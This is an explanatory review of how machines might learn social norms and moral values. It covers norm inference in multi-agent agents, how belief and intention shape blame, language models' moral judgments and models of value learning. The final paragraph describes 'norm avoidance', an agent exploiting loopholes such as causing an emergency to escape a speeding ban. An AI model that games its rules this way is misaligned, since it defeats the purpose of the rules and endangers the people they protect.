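A controlled comparison would put two newcomers in the same group of experienced agents. Both would already know how to forage and would have the same view, model of the environment and list of rules. They would observe the same actions and punishments. The first would look for rules that make the experienced agents' actions sensible plans, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent does. The second would only count how often each kind of action occurs and how often punishment follows. If the second learned nearly as fast, the rule list and the built-in knowledge would explain most of the advantage.

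The counting agent would probably do well with rules that people often break and are punished for breaking. The planning agent should do better where everyone complies, because it can recognise that a hungry agent has left an apple alone. Removing the list from both would show how much each depends on it. Researchers would also have to count the experience used to learn the model of the environment, which may take millions of steps.

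### Does a norm consist of beliefs about beliefs?

A philosopher might accept all these results and still deny that the agents have norms. Bicchieri's definition of a social norm includes beliefs about what others think one should do, so an agent that cannot represent beliefs cannot have social norms in her sense, however well it behaves.

People's motives for complying matter too. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes complying with a norm for its own sake from complying for some further benefit, and proposes measuring the difference by how much compliance depends on external rewards. By this measure, Köster and colleagues' agents comply only for a further benefit, because their only gain from obeying the pointless rule is avoiding punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents also comply to avoid punishment, but they enforce norms partly for an internal reward.

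Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people have an innate mechanism for norms. One part detects behaviour that signals a norm, infers the rule and stores it. The other holds the stored rules and motivates people to obey them for their own sake and to punish those who don't. A mechanism like this could work from behaviour alone, without attributing beliefs. Ren and colleagues' agents have a similar design, with a database of rules that guides both compliance and complaints, so the design is workable, though this doesn't show whether people are born with it.

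Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that humans did not evolve a special mechanism for norms. She points out that reading is important and widespread, yet nobody thinks that humans evolved a special mechanism for it. If people had a mechanism specifically for rules about what is allowed, facts about what is common should have little effect on their judgments. But in one study, children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who preferred another, and explained this with phrases such as "that's not allowed". This is evidence against a specialised mechanism, though it does not suggest that norms require mindreading.

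On Heyes's account, young children learn norms through the same general processes they use to learn everything else, and many other animals have these processes too. Children share toys because sharing has brought smiles and hugs, and they object to unfamiliar behaviour because surprises are unpleasant. They build explicit ideas about what others expect only later, through conversation, using mindreading and reasoning. Brain studies offer some support. When adults learn that others agree with their opinion of a face or a piece of music, the brain's reward system responds, as it does to food or money.

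Heyes has the most difficulty explaining why three-year-olds protest when a puppet departs from an action they have seen an adult perform only once. She suggests that the adult's action is familiar because it has just happened, and that children expect approval for copying it. Familiarity cannot fully explain the protests, because in the 2011 study by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, children protested only if the adult had seemed to know the action already. Heyes could reply that adults have rewarded children for copying confident people. She proposes a test in which experimenters first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning explains the protests, the children should then object when the puppet copies the adult. Nobody had run this experiment when she wrote.

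In Heyes's account, children learn to comply with norms before they learn to enforce them, whereas Köster and colleagues' agents learned to enforce first. This is probably because children grow up among adults who already reward good behaviour, while the agents had no reason to comply until enough of them had learned to punish.

Heyes's later, explicit stage might also require little mindreading. She notes that people can think of an expectation as belonging to a group or a situation, as in "we drive on the right here", rather than as a state of somebody's mind. Cultures seem to differ in how much they rely on each way of thinking. On Nguna Island in Vanuatu, 38% of children aged 12 to 14 failed a false-belief test that American children usually pass at four or five. It is hard to believe that the children who failed lack social norms, so passing such a test is probably not necessary for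 having them. They may still understand beliefs in ways the test missed.

A broad definition of norms makes it easier to show that they don't require mindreading, but it may count too many behaviours as norms. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a reply to Heyes, asks whether her view implies that fruit flies have norms. Female flies that watch others mate come to prefer males of the same colour, and such preferences can spread as local traditions. Heyes can answer that behaviour counts as compliance only if it fits what the group enforces or says is right. This condition would exclude the flies and the language models that agreed on a name, but include agents that punish.

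Andrews (2009), in *Understanding Norms Without a Theory of Mind*, reverses the usual order by arguing that a grasp of norms leads people to develop a theory of mind. She points out that most everyday predictions do not require attributing beliefs and desires. We expect a waiter to take our order because that is what waiters do, and we expect a helpful colleague to be helpful again. We think about people's reasons mainly when they act unexpectedly, as when a normally calm colleague shouts obscenities at a girl in the street. To find this odd, we must already have some idea of how people ought to behave. A theory of mind then helps us explain the behaviour and perhaps excuse it.

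The developmental evidence partly fits the idea that agents can learn norms without modelling minds, since children enforce rules before most of them pass false-belief tasks. But children understand even earlier that people have different desires, and Andrews's argument concerns only a full theory of mind, which attributes both a belief and a desire to someone as their reason for acting. Smetana also found that moral judgments and theory of mind predict each other over time, which suggests that each influences the other.

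The step from surprise to norms is the weakest part of Andrews's argument. People can be surprised by something that is merely rare, as she acknowledges with the example of seeing a left-handed person for the first time. She answers that only a breach of a norm makes us ask for the person's reasons. Yet we might also ask why a friend took an unusual route home, although no norm forbids it.

Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki have developed the related view that people become easier to understand because they shape one another to fit shared norms. Someone who promises to come at eight is under pressure to do so, so others can predict when she will come without investigating her motives. Zawidzki calls this "mindshaping" and argues that it had to come before sophisticated mindreading, because otherwise people's behaviour would have too many possible explanations. The same problem makes inverse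 planning so demanding for machines.

Vinitsky and colleagues observed a simple version of this effect. Once agents were rewarded for acting in agreement with their classifiers, the classifiers quickly became more accurate at predicting who would zap whom, because the agents changed their behaviour to match the predictions. The norm made the group more predictable to agents that had no theory of mind. This supports the claim that norms can partly substitute for mindreading, but it is not evidence about which came first in human evolution.

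## Why must a machine know what someone believed in order to judge what they did?

What a person believed often determines whether an act was a crime, an accident or a favour. A machine that records only acts and their effects cannot tell these apart. Adults in Western countries usually give belief more weight than outcome, but this varies between societies and between kinds of wrong. Some rules apply regardless of belief. So a machine has to work out both what someone believed and how much that matters under the rule in question.

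### Sugar or poison

In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) varied what a person believes separately from what happens. In a typical story from this research, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The story has four versions because she may think the powder is sugar or poison, and in either case it may really be sugar or poison.

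| | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
|---|---|---|
| Grace thinks it is sugar | Nothing wrong | Accidental harm |
| Grace thinks it is poison | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

Tsoi and Young (2018) report in *Moral reasoning* that adults find a failed attempt to harm someone less permissible than an accident that does hurt someone. In many cases, adults think a failed attempt is just as wrong as a successful one. Outcomes matter more when people decide on a punishment than when they judge how wrong the act was.

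If a story doesn't mention what someone believed, people infer it from what they know of the person. In one study, participants played an investment game and then judged harmful things that the other players had supposedly done in the past, such as shrinking a roommate's sweater. They thought the same act was more intentional, and more blameworthy, if the player had treated them unfairly in the game.

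Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, tested whether such judgments depend on a brain region above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about others' beliefs. They disrupted it briefly with magnetic pulses, before participants made their judgments in one experiment and while they made them in another. The disruption made participants rely less on what the character believed. In particular, they judged attempted harms more permissible than they did after pulses to a control site, presumably because the harmless outcome counted for more.

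If the right temporo-parietal junction supplies information about beliefs, disrupting it should make people judge attempted harms less harshly and accidental harms more harshly. Stimulation has mainly changed judgments of attempts in some studies and of accidents in others, according to *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues, 2016). The results support the idea that moral judgment draws on theory of mind, but the region's exact contribution is unclear.

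### Where intention counts for less

Belief matters less when people judge violations of purity, such as incest or eating forbidden food, than when they judge harm. Tsoi and Young describe a study in which someone puts peanuts in a cousin's food, either knowing or not knowing about the cousin's allergy. Participants thought it was much worse to do this knowingly. When someone slept with a long-lost sibling, it made less difference whether the person knew they were related. Participants also thought it was worse to nearly sleep with a real sibling, stopped only by a fire alarm, than to sleep with a stranger mistaken for a sibling.

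*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports how 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional, judged stories about four kinds of wrongdoing. Overall, the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale were five times higher if the character had acted deliberately or had a motive. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning a village well. For breaking a food taboo it was only 1.5, which could be due to chance.

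Intention had the largest effect in the two Western communities and no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Yet people on Yasawa largely excused a man who hit somebody in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. No society excused a man who hit somebody because he sincerely believed that hitting weak people is good for them.

Clark Barrett, who led that study, later argued against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about mental states. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in a well. They would then be taking the poisoner's belief into account, but blaming him for a mistake he should not have made. In another experiment they review, prompting people to focus on a character's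 thoughts changed the judgments of Yasawa islanders more than those of North Americans. The islanders could evidently use this information but may not do so by default.

In the data from the ten societies, the effect of intention varied about as much between societies as between kinds of wrong. A machine that learned from people in Los Angeles how far a mistake excuses theft would therefore be poor at predicting opinions on Yasawa.

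### Telling a means from a side effect

A person may foresee effects that she isn't aiming for, so a machine that knows what she believed and wanted must still work out what she intended. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, gave a machine a test for this. The machine first calculates the person's best plan and what she can expect to result from it. It then removes one of these outcomes from its model of her decision and calculates the best plan again. If the plan changes, she intended that outcome; otherwise, it was a side effect.

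They applied the test to two versions of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a woman can throw a switch that diverts it towards one man. In the first, the man is on a side track that leads away from the five. In the second, his track loops back to them, and the trolley will stop only because it hits him.

To work through the test with simple numbers, suppose that each death costs her 1 and throwing the switch costs her 0.01.

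| Version | What the machine removes | Value of throwing the switch | Value of doing nothing | Does she still throw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Nothing | −1.01 | −5 | Yes |
| Side track | The man's death | −0.01 | −5 | Yes |
| Side track | The deaths of the five | −1.01 | 0 | No |
| Loop | The man's death, though the trolley still hits him | −0.01 | −5 | Yes |
| Loop | The collision with the man | −5.01 | −5 | No |

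On the side track, she intends to save the five, and the man's death is a side effect. On the loop, she also intends the trolley to hit him, because otherwise it would go on to kill the five. This could explain why people find throwing the switch less permissible on the loop, although five people live and one dies in both versions. The test also implies that she intends the trolley to hit him but not to kill him, which is a very fine distinction when the collision is almost certain to be fatal.

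Testing for intention by removing outcomes one at a time can miss outcomes that the agent intended. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and that either death alone would be reason enough for him. If the machine removes one death, he still plants the bomb to cause the other, so he seems to intend neither. The solution is to look for the smallest set of outcomes whose removal would change his mind, which here contains both deaths.

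Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then combined intention with the number of lives at stake to predict how permissible people would find an act:

permissibility = 0.8 × *I* + 0.2 × *L*

*I* = 1 / (1 + exp(−7(0.3 − *P*)))

*L* = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × *D*))

*P* is the probability that the person intended harm, and *D* is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. When one death saves five people, *D* is 4 and *L* is 0.77. Permissibility drops from 0.84 if an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the person intended harm to 0.31 if the observer thinks the chance is 50%.

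They asked 100 people about 11 arrangements of the side track. The people in the trolley's path were one, two or five strangers, or the brother of the man at the switch. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97. The model had several adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier, but a version with fewer still reached 0.95. The experiment did not include the loop, so the evidence for that comparison comes from earlier studies.

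The brother made the task harder because participants also had to infer which norm the man at the switch was following. If he sacrificed two strangers to save his brother, participants tended to conclude that he put loved ones first, rather than that he wanted the strangers dead. If he sacrificed his brother to save two strangers, he might believe that all lives count equally, or he might want his brother dead. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the norm, the desire and the intention together, much as inverse planning infers beliefs and desires together.

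### How much is someone to blame?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. It depends on how much more likely a person's action *a* made a bad outcome than some alternative *b* would have:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *b*))

blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here *c* is how much more *b* would have cost the person than *a*, or 0 if it would have cost no more. *N* is a number larger than any such extra cost, and the larger *N* is, the less the extra cost reduces the blame. The person's blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest value across all the alternatives.

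In their example, six people will die if someone does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. If he does nothing, his blameworthiness for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For each of the other five deaths it is 0, because he could not have prevented them. If pulling the lever would also burn his hands, at a cost of 2, and *N* is 10, his blameworthiness for the sixth death falls to 0.8 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.64.

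The probabilities are the ones the agent held before acting, so the result doesn't depend on luck. Suppose that the poison is always fatal and that Grace could have left the coffee alone without losing anything. If she was 99% sure that the powder was sugar, her blameworthiness for her friend's death is 0.01. If she was 99% sure that it was poison, her blameworthiness is 0.99, even if the powder turns out to be sugar and her friend enjoys the coffee. This matches the way adults judge attempts and accidents.

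But a machine should not judge a person only by what they actually believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading a warning about patients with heart conditions. If he thought the risk of death was 0.001 but the risk given in the warning was 0.3, his blameworthiness is 0.001 by his own estimate and 0.3 by the one he should have had. They recommend the second figure. The formula works with either, so somebody has to decide what a reasonable person would have known, and people disagree about that.

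Blameworthiness in this sense also does not depend on intention. The woman who diverts the trolley onto the side track is fully blameworthy for the man's death, since he would certainly have lived if she had done nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, alongside intention and whether the act caused the harm.

### Do language models judge by what they say people believe?

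Language models can recognise that someone made an innocent mistake and still judge them as if they had known the truth. Gu and colleagues found this with stories like the one about Mary and the mouldy crisps. They asked whether people had acted sensibly rather than whether they were to blame, so models might do better with a story like Grace's, where the moral issue is more obvious.

Models can also agree with people about someone's character but disagree about that person's motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two groups of people. The models and the people rated a doctor who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it. The table shows how much higher the ratings were, on a six-point scale, when the doctor reported the fraud.

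| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People rated a whistleblower as more dutiful than a doctor who kept quiet, but also somewhat more hostile and no more eager to help. Every model rated the whistleblower as more eager to help. People who saw hostility in the doctor also tended to rate his character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. The ratings show that a model can give a verdict like a human's while giving a different account of why someone acted, though they don't show that either people or models first inferred a motive and then judged the doctor by it.

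Most models distinguish harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect, at least in famous examples. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) compares diverting a trolley onto a side track with pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. The models generally distinguished the two cases, citing intention and the wrongness of using a person as an instrument, although Gemini applied the same arithmetic to both. *CORDA* (2026) reports that models follow a given ranking of moral principles more readily when doing so requires pulling a lever than when it requires killing a patient for his organs. It suggests that safety training has taught them to avoid whatever resembles direct harm.

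Pushing a man and cutting out his organs are both more violent than throwing a switch, so these comparisons can't show whether the models' judgments depend on intention or violence. The loop would be a better test because the physical action is the same as on the side track. The stories are also so well known that a model may have learned the usual answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models matched people's judgments on 30 moral scenarios but often failed to account for changes of a few words. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, while the models mostly rated the two campaigns alike. In Grace's story, too, the moral difference may depend on a single word, "sugar" or "poison".

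None of these studies varied belief and outcome separately. Researchers could do so by giving a model all four versions of an unfamiliar story and asking what the character believed and how wrong the act was. If the model correctly identified an accident but judged it just as wrong as a deliberate harm, its judgment would not reflect the belief it had attributed to the character.

### When an accident looks like permission

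The same problem affects an agent that is still learning a group's norms. Suppose Grace puts sugar in the coffee, knowing it is sugar, and nobody minds. On another day she does the same thing with the same result, but she believes the sugar is poison, and people are outraged when they find out. An agent that records only actions, outcomes and reactions cannot find a rule that fits both days. It might learn to rely on a visible clue, such as a skull on the jar's label, but that clue would mislead it if Grace had not seen the label.

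Mistakes can also hide a norm. In the earlier orchard example, seeing a fifth person pick an apple lowered the stranger's probability that there was a rule from 0.84 to 0.27. That calculation assumed the picker would have known about any rule. If the picker thought the orchard was her own, she would have been just as likely to pick the apple whether or not there was a rule, so the probability should stay at 0.84. If the stranger thinks there is an even chance that the picker made this mistake, it should fall only to 0.74.

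Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents assume that everyone else knows the norms, so they would treat her mistake as evidence that picking apples is allowed. An agent that learns from punishment could make the same error if the villagers forgave her. Once an agent has learned the rule, it may instead punish her for an innocent mistake. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents would be prone to this because they decide whom to punish from a single image, which may not show what she believed.

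### Rules that make no allowance for mistakes

Some norms apply whatever a person believed. Under *strict liability*, people are responsible for a harm or an offence even if they neither intended nor foresaw it. Barrett and Saxe cite a survey of historical records that found such rules, usually for killings, in 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information. American adults without legal training also tend to disregard intention when judging violations of fixed limits, such as speeding. In evolutionary models, cooperation can remain stable even if people respond only to others' visible actions and the results. A machine that enforces a speed limit therefore doesn't need theory of mind.

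Such rules usually cover only part of a society's morality. In Madagascar, many people believe that incest brings failed crops and deaths, whether or not the couple knew they were related. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people understand the role of intention very well, even in cases of incest. They treat blame and the danger to the community as separate questions. If someone accidentally breaks a neighbour's bucket, an apology and a replacement are enough, but deliberate damage can lead to a village assembly and a penalty.

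A machine would also need to know whether it was deciding who should pay for the damage or who deserved punishment. Americans tend to think that an accident victim should receive compensation even if nobody meant any harm, but they reserve punitive damages for conduct such as reckless indifference.

An agent could consider both "do not take a neighbour's apples" and "do not knowingly take a neighbour's apples" as possible rules. The two differ only when somebody takes the apples by mistake, so the agent has to see how the group treats that person to tell which rule it follows. Even to learn that a rule ignores what people believe, the agent must be able to recognise that someone was mistaken.

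## How could an agent acquire moral values rather than local rules?

An agent that has learned only a village's rules doesn't know what to do in a situation that no rule covers. If it also knows how much the villagers care about one another and about outsiders, it can often work out what they would do. The most detailed model of moral learning infers how much weight people give to each other's welfare and uses this to set the agent's own weights. An agent that learns this way can develop values that nobody around it holds, but the agent has no way to tell whether its values are good.

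### Six reasons to care about someone

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, describe a person who cares about others with this utility function:

*U*ᵢ = *w*(self) · *R*ᵢ + (1 − *w*(self)) · Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · *R*ⱼ

*R*ᵢ is person *i*'s own welfare, *w*(self) is the weight she puts on it, and αᵢⱼ is how much she values the welfare of another person *j*. A learner could try to estimate a separate α for every pair of people, but it would then know nothing about anyone new. The model therefore derives α from a few principles:

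αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ *w*ᵢ(*p*) · *f*ₚ(*i*, *j*)

Here *w*ᵢ(*p*) is the weight that person *i* gives to principle *p*, and *f*ₚ is 1 if the principle applies to the pair and 0 if it doesn't. The six principles are self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (people with whom person *i* has a cooperative relationship) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends). A person's six weights add up to 1. The remaining term, φᵢⱼ, is any personal feeling *i* has for *j* that the principles don't account for, such as love or hatred.

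### From three villagers to a stranger

Suppose a child has worked out the weights of three villagers, none of whom gives any weight to reciprocity.

| | Self | Kin | In-group | All people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Cleo | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A traveller arrives from another village and meets Dan, a fourth villager, whom the child has never seen make a choice. The child's best guess is that Dan has the average weights. Only the "all people" principle covers the traveller, so her α is 0.10. If Dan gives up 1 unit of welfare to help her, he loses 0.5 × 1 in utility and gains 0.5 × 0.10 for each unit she receives, so he should help only if she gains more than 10 units. For a fellow villager, α is 0.25 and the threshold is 4. For his sister, who falls under three principles,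 α is 0.50 and the threshold is 2. If the traveller turns out to be Dan's cousin, her α rises to 0.35 and the threshold drops to about 3. The child can predict all this without having seen anyone in Dan's position.

The child infers the weights by inverse planning. Suppose she thinks that Ana either has the average weights in the table or is impartial, with 0.5 on herself and 0.5 on all people. Ana then refuses to give up 1 unit so that the traveller can gain 5. With β = 5, the value used in the simulations, she would refuse with probability 0.78 if she had the average weights and 0.02 if she were impartial. If the child started out thinking both equally likely, the probability that Ana has the average weights rises from 0.5 to 0.97. The same choice about Ana's sister would have taught the child nothing, because a sister's α is 0.50 in both cases.

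The full model assumes that people's weights vary around an average for their group, and it uses *hierarchical* inference to estimate both the group's average and each individual's weights together. Learning about Ana therefore changes what the child expects of Dan, and Dan's own choices can later correct that expectation.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this with a simulated society of 20 agents, split into two groups, in which each agent had one relative. A learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, most of them made by its own relative and group. In some choices the actor could accept a loss to help another agent, and in others it chose which of two agents would benefit. The learner soon had good estimates for its relative and its own group, but remained very uncertain about the other group. It knew from the start who was related to whom and who belonged to which group, but had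 to infer who cooperated with whom. It quickly identified the members of the wider cooperative community, but was slower and less accurate at identifying individual friendships.

These simulations include no data from children. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues want to explain how people learn so much from so little, yet even the smallest sample contains 25 choices per agent on average. The simulated agents also chose exactly as the learner assumed, using the same six principles, so the results show that the method works when its assumptions are true. One assumption is that everyone knows what their choices will lead to, so the model attributes values to people but never false beliefs. If Ana refused because she wrongly thought the traveller was rich, the learner would conclude that she cares little about outsiders.

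### Taking on the values of people one loves

An agent that knows what others value may still not share their values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners also have preferences about which values to hold. One of these is *external alignment*, a preference for being like the people one values. The learner chooses its weights *w* to maximise

*U*(external) = −Σᵢ αᵢ · Σₚ (*w*(*p*) − *w*ᵢ(*p*))²

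where αᵢ is how much the learner currently values person *i*. If the αs stay fixed, the best choice is an average of other people's weights in which each person counts in proportion to how much the learner values them.

Suppose Ana's daughter is at first attached only to her mother and copies her mother's weights. She then gives every villager an α of 0.2 (0.1 for in-group and 0.1 for all people), so she starts to learn from them too. If she has ten neighbours who each put 0.2 on the in-group, one round of learning raises her own in-group weight from her mother's 0.1 to 0.12 if her attachment to her mother is very strong (φ = 10), or to 0.18 if it is weak (φ = 0.1). In the simulations, likewise, learners with a strong attachment ended up with their caregiver's weights, while those with a weak one ended up close to their group's average.

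Learners can also become attached to a moral exemplar. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention Martin Luther King, whose admirers copied his impartial values as well as his protests. A demagogue can narrow people's values by the same process. They also suggest that the effect of punishment depends on who gives it. A scolding from someone a child loves reveals what that person values and may change the child's own values, whereas a scolding from a stranger may only change what the child does. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained on public sanctions could not make this distinction.

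External alignment can only spread values that someone in the society already holds. An average of the society's weights always lies between the lowest and the highest, so if nobody cares about outsiders, no child will learn to care about them this way.

### When affection and principle disagree

The second preference, *internal alignment*, is for principles that fit one's feelings about particular people. The learner chooses *w* to maximise

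*U*(internal) = −Σᵢ [αᵢ − Σₚ *w*(*p*) · *f*ₚ(*i*)]²

The first term in the brackets is how much the learner actually values person *i*, feelings included. The second is how much she would value that person based on her principles alone.

Suppose a woman with the average weights in the table knows a sister, a neighbour and one outsider, and comes to love the outsider, with φ = 0.4. Under her principles he would count for 0.10, but she now values him at 0.50. Only the "all people" principle covers him, so its weight has to rise. If her weight on herself stays at 0.5 and no weight can be negative, the best fit is 0.125 for kin, 0 for the in-group and 0.375 for all people. Her α for outsiders she has never met therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.375, and she would give up 1 to help one of them if he gained about 3, where before he would have had to gain 10.

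If she also knows nine outsiders for whom she has no special feelings, her weight on all people rises less, to only 0.14 in the first round. Further rounds would raise it again, because the gap between her love and her principles remains.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues contrast loving a saint with loving a sinner. Someone who loves a saint can copy the saint's values. A sinner has no values worth copying, but someone who loves him may come to value everyone, because no narrower principle includes him. In one of their examples, a father with homophobic views discovers that his son is gay, and he may give up the view that gay people are outsiders. They acknowledge that he could instead decide that his son is an exception, love him less, or live with the inconsistency.

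Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied how a society's values might change by having each generation learn from the one before. The first generation mostly valued kin and members of their own group. In every generation, some agents formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver. When these attachments were random, about half were to members of the other group. Values hardly changed when 5% of agents formed one. At 15%, the society became impartial after many generations, and at 25% it took only three. When agents instead formed attachments mainly to those they already met often, the society took about ten generations to become impartial at 25%, and values hardly changed at 5%. Without internal alignment, values barely changed at any of these rates.

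An exemplar changed values within one generation. The change persisted, but it grew only if later generations kept learning from the exemplar, as people do when they retell a saint's life.

In another simulation, a society that began with impartial values kept them, even though its members mostly formed attachments within their own group. The values lasted because someone who already values everyone has no conflict to resolve when she loves a neighbour. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet", but their simulation included only positive feelings. When they gave a single impartial learner a hatred of one person, its values narrowed. A society in which many people had such experiences might well lose its impartiality, so the ratchet is not a reason to expect steady moral progress.

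### Values that nobody has expressed

In this model each person's welfare is a single number that the learner already knows. In real life Dan would have to work out what would be good for the traveller, perhaps in circumstances that neither of them has faced before. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. For example, he has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so a machine could not learn from his behaviour that he doesn't want one there.

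De Font-Reaulx argues that such values are predictable because people hold most of them for the sake of others. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σₓ Impact(*o*, *x*)

where *r*(*o*) is its value for its own sake. Impact(*o*, *x*) is how much better or worse the person expects things to be, as regards some further outcome *x*, if *o* happens than if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 10% to 2%, and having flu is worth −10 to her. The vaccination is then worth 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

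A machine using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer from a woman's visit to a clinic for a vaccine that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have no reason to warn her about a visitor with flu. A machine that represents why she wants the vaccine can infer that she would want the warning too.

The proposal is a formula rather than a tested system, and it leaves the most basic values to be learned in some other way. It also requires the machine to know what people believe, and those beliefs can be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone to smoke if that person smokes only because he thinks it is harmless.

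### How far does a rule reach?

Weights on people's welfare also don't capture rules about what one may do to people. For example, most people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for forbidden acts to the utility function, but they don't model how anyone learns which acts are forbidden.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that people can learn such distinctions from examples. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about their experiments, participants who saw examples of someone breaking a rule by causing an outcome applied the rule to other people who caused such outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent them.

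Nichols and colleagues explain this by the *size principle*, according to which examples favour the narrowest rule that covers them all. Suppose a rule against dropping litter forbids ten kinds of conduct, and a broader rule against dropping it or leaving it lying forbids twenty. If examples are drawn at random from what the rule forbids, each example of dropping litter has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. Three such examples favour the narrow rule by 2³, or 8 to 1. If both rules were equally likely at first, the narrow one now has a probability of about 0.89. If the broad rule were in force, at least one of the three examples would probably have been about litter left lying.

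A single example would raise the probability only to 0.67. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that one example is enough for people to conclude that a rule forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it. They suggest that people learn to expect such rules because most of the rules they meet are of this kind.

People also have to learn who must obey a rule. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) reports research in which 480 adults and 120 children saw members of one of two invented groups break an unfamiliar rule. Adults and children aged seven and eight used the statistical evidence to judge whether the rule also applied to the other group. Children aged five and six tended to apply it to everyone, whatever the evidence. Both adults and children applied the rule to everyone more often than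 an unbiased Bayesian learner would, which counts against the idea that people are born expecting every rule to apply only within one group. Unlike the simulations, this research provides evidence from real learners, but it concerns who has to follow a rule rather than whose welfare matters.

### Values that designers choose

Instead of leaving an agent to find its values by watching people, designers can build them into its reward. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi did this in 2023 with agents that played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, but the reward expressed a moral view. One kind of agent received the two players' total payoff, and another received a reward for equality:

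1 − |my payoff − your payoff| / (my payoff + your payoff)

The table applies both to the prisoner's dilemma from the first section.

| Outcome | My money | Total reward | Equality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| I defect, the other cooperates | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| I cooperate, the other defects | 0 | 4 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for both players' total payoff does best to cooperate whatever the other player does. An agent rewarded for equality earns the same reward when both defect and end up poor as when both cooperate. A third kind of agent loses points for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. None of them needs to know what its partner thinks. Tennant and colleagues later trained a small language model with similar rewards, and it gave up a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Such agents keep their values whatever their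 neighbours do, but those values depend entirely on the reward formula the designer chooses.

Designers can also write the norms down. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, an agent learns its task by trial and error while adviser programs representing parties such as the user and the police judge whether it is breaking a norm. The advisers exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the situation, so a good reason can create an exception and a further reason can cancel it. This makes the judgments easy to inspect, but designers often have to write the norms by hand.

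The thesis also identifies a problem it calls norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits loopholes in its norms. For example, if a ban on speeding lapses in an emergency, an agent in a hurry could gain by causing an emergency. This would break no rule, but an agent that cared about the people the ban protects would have a reason not to do it.

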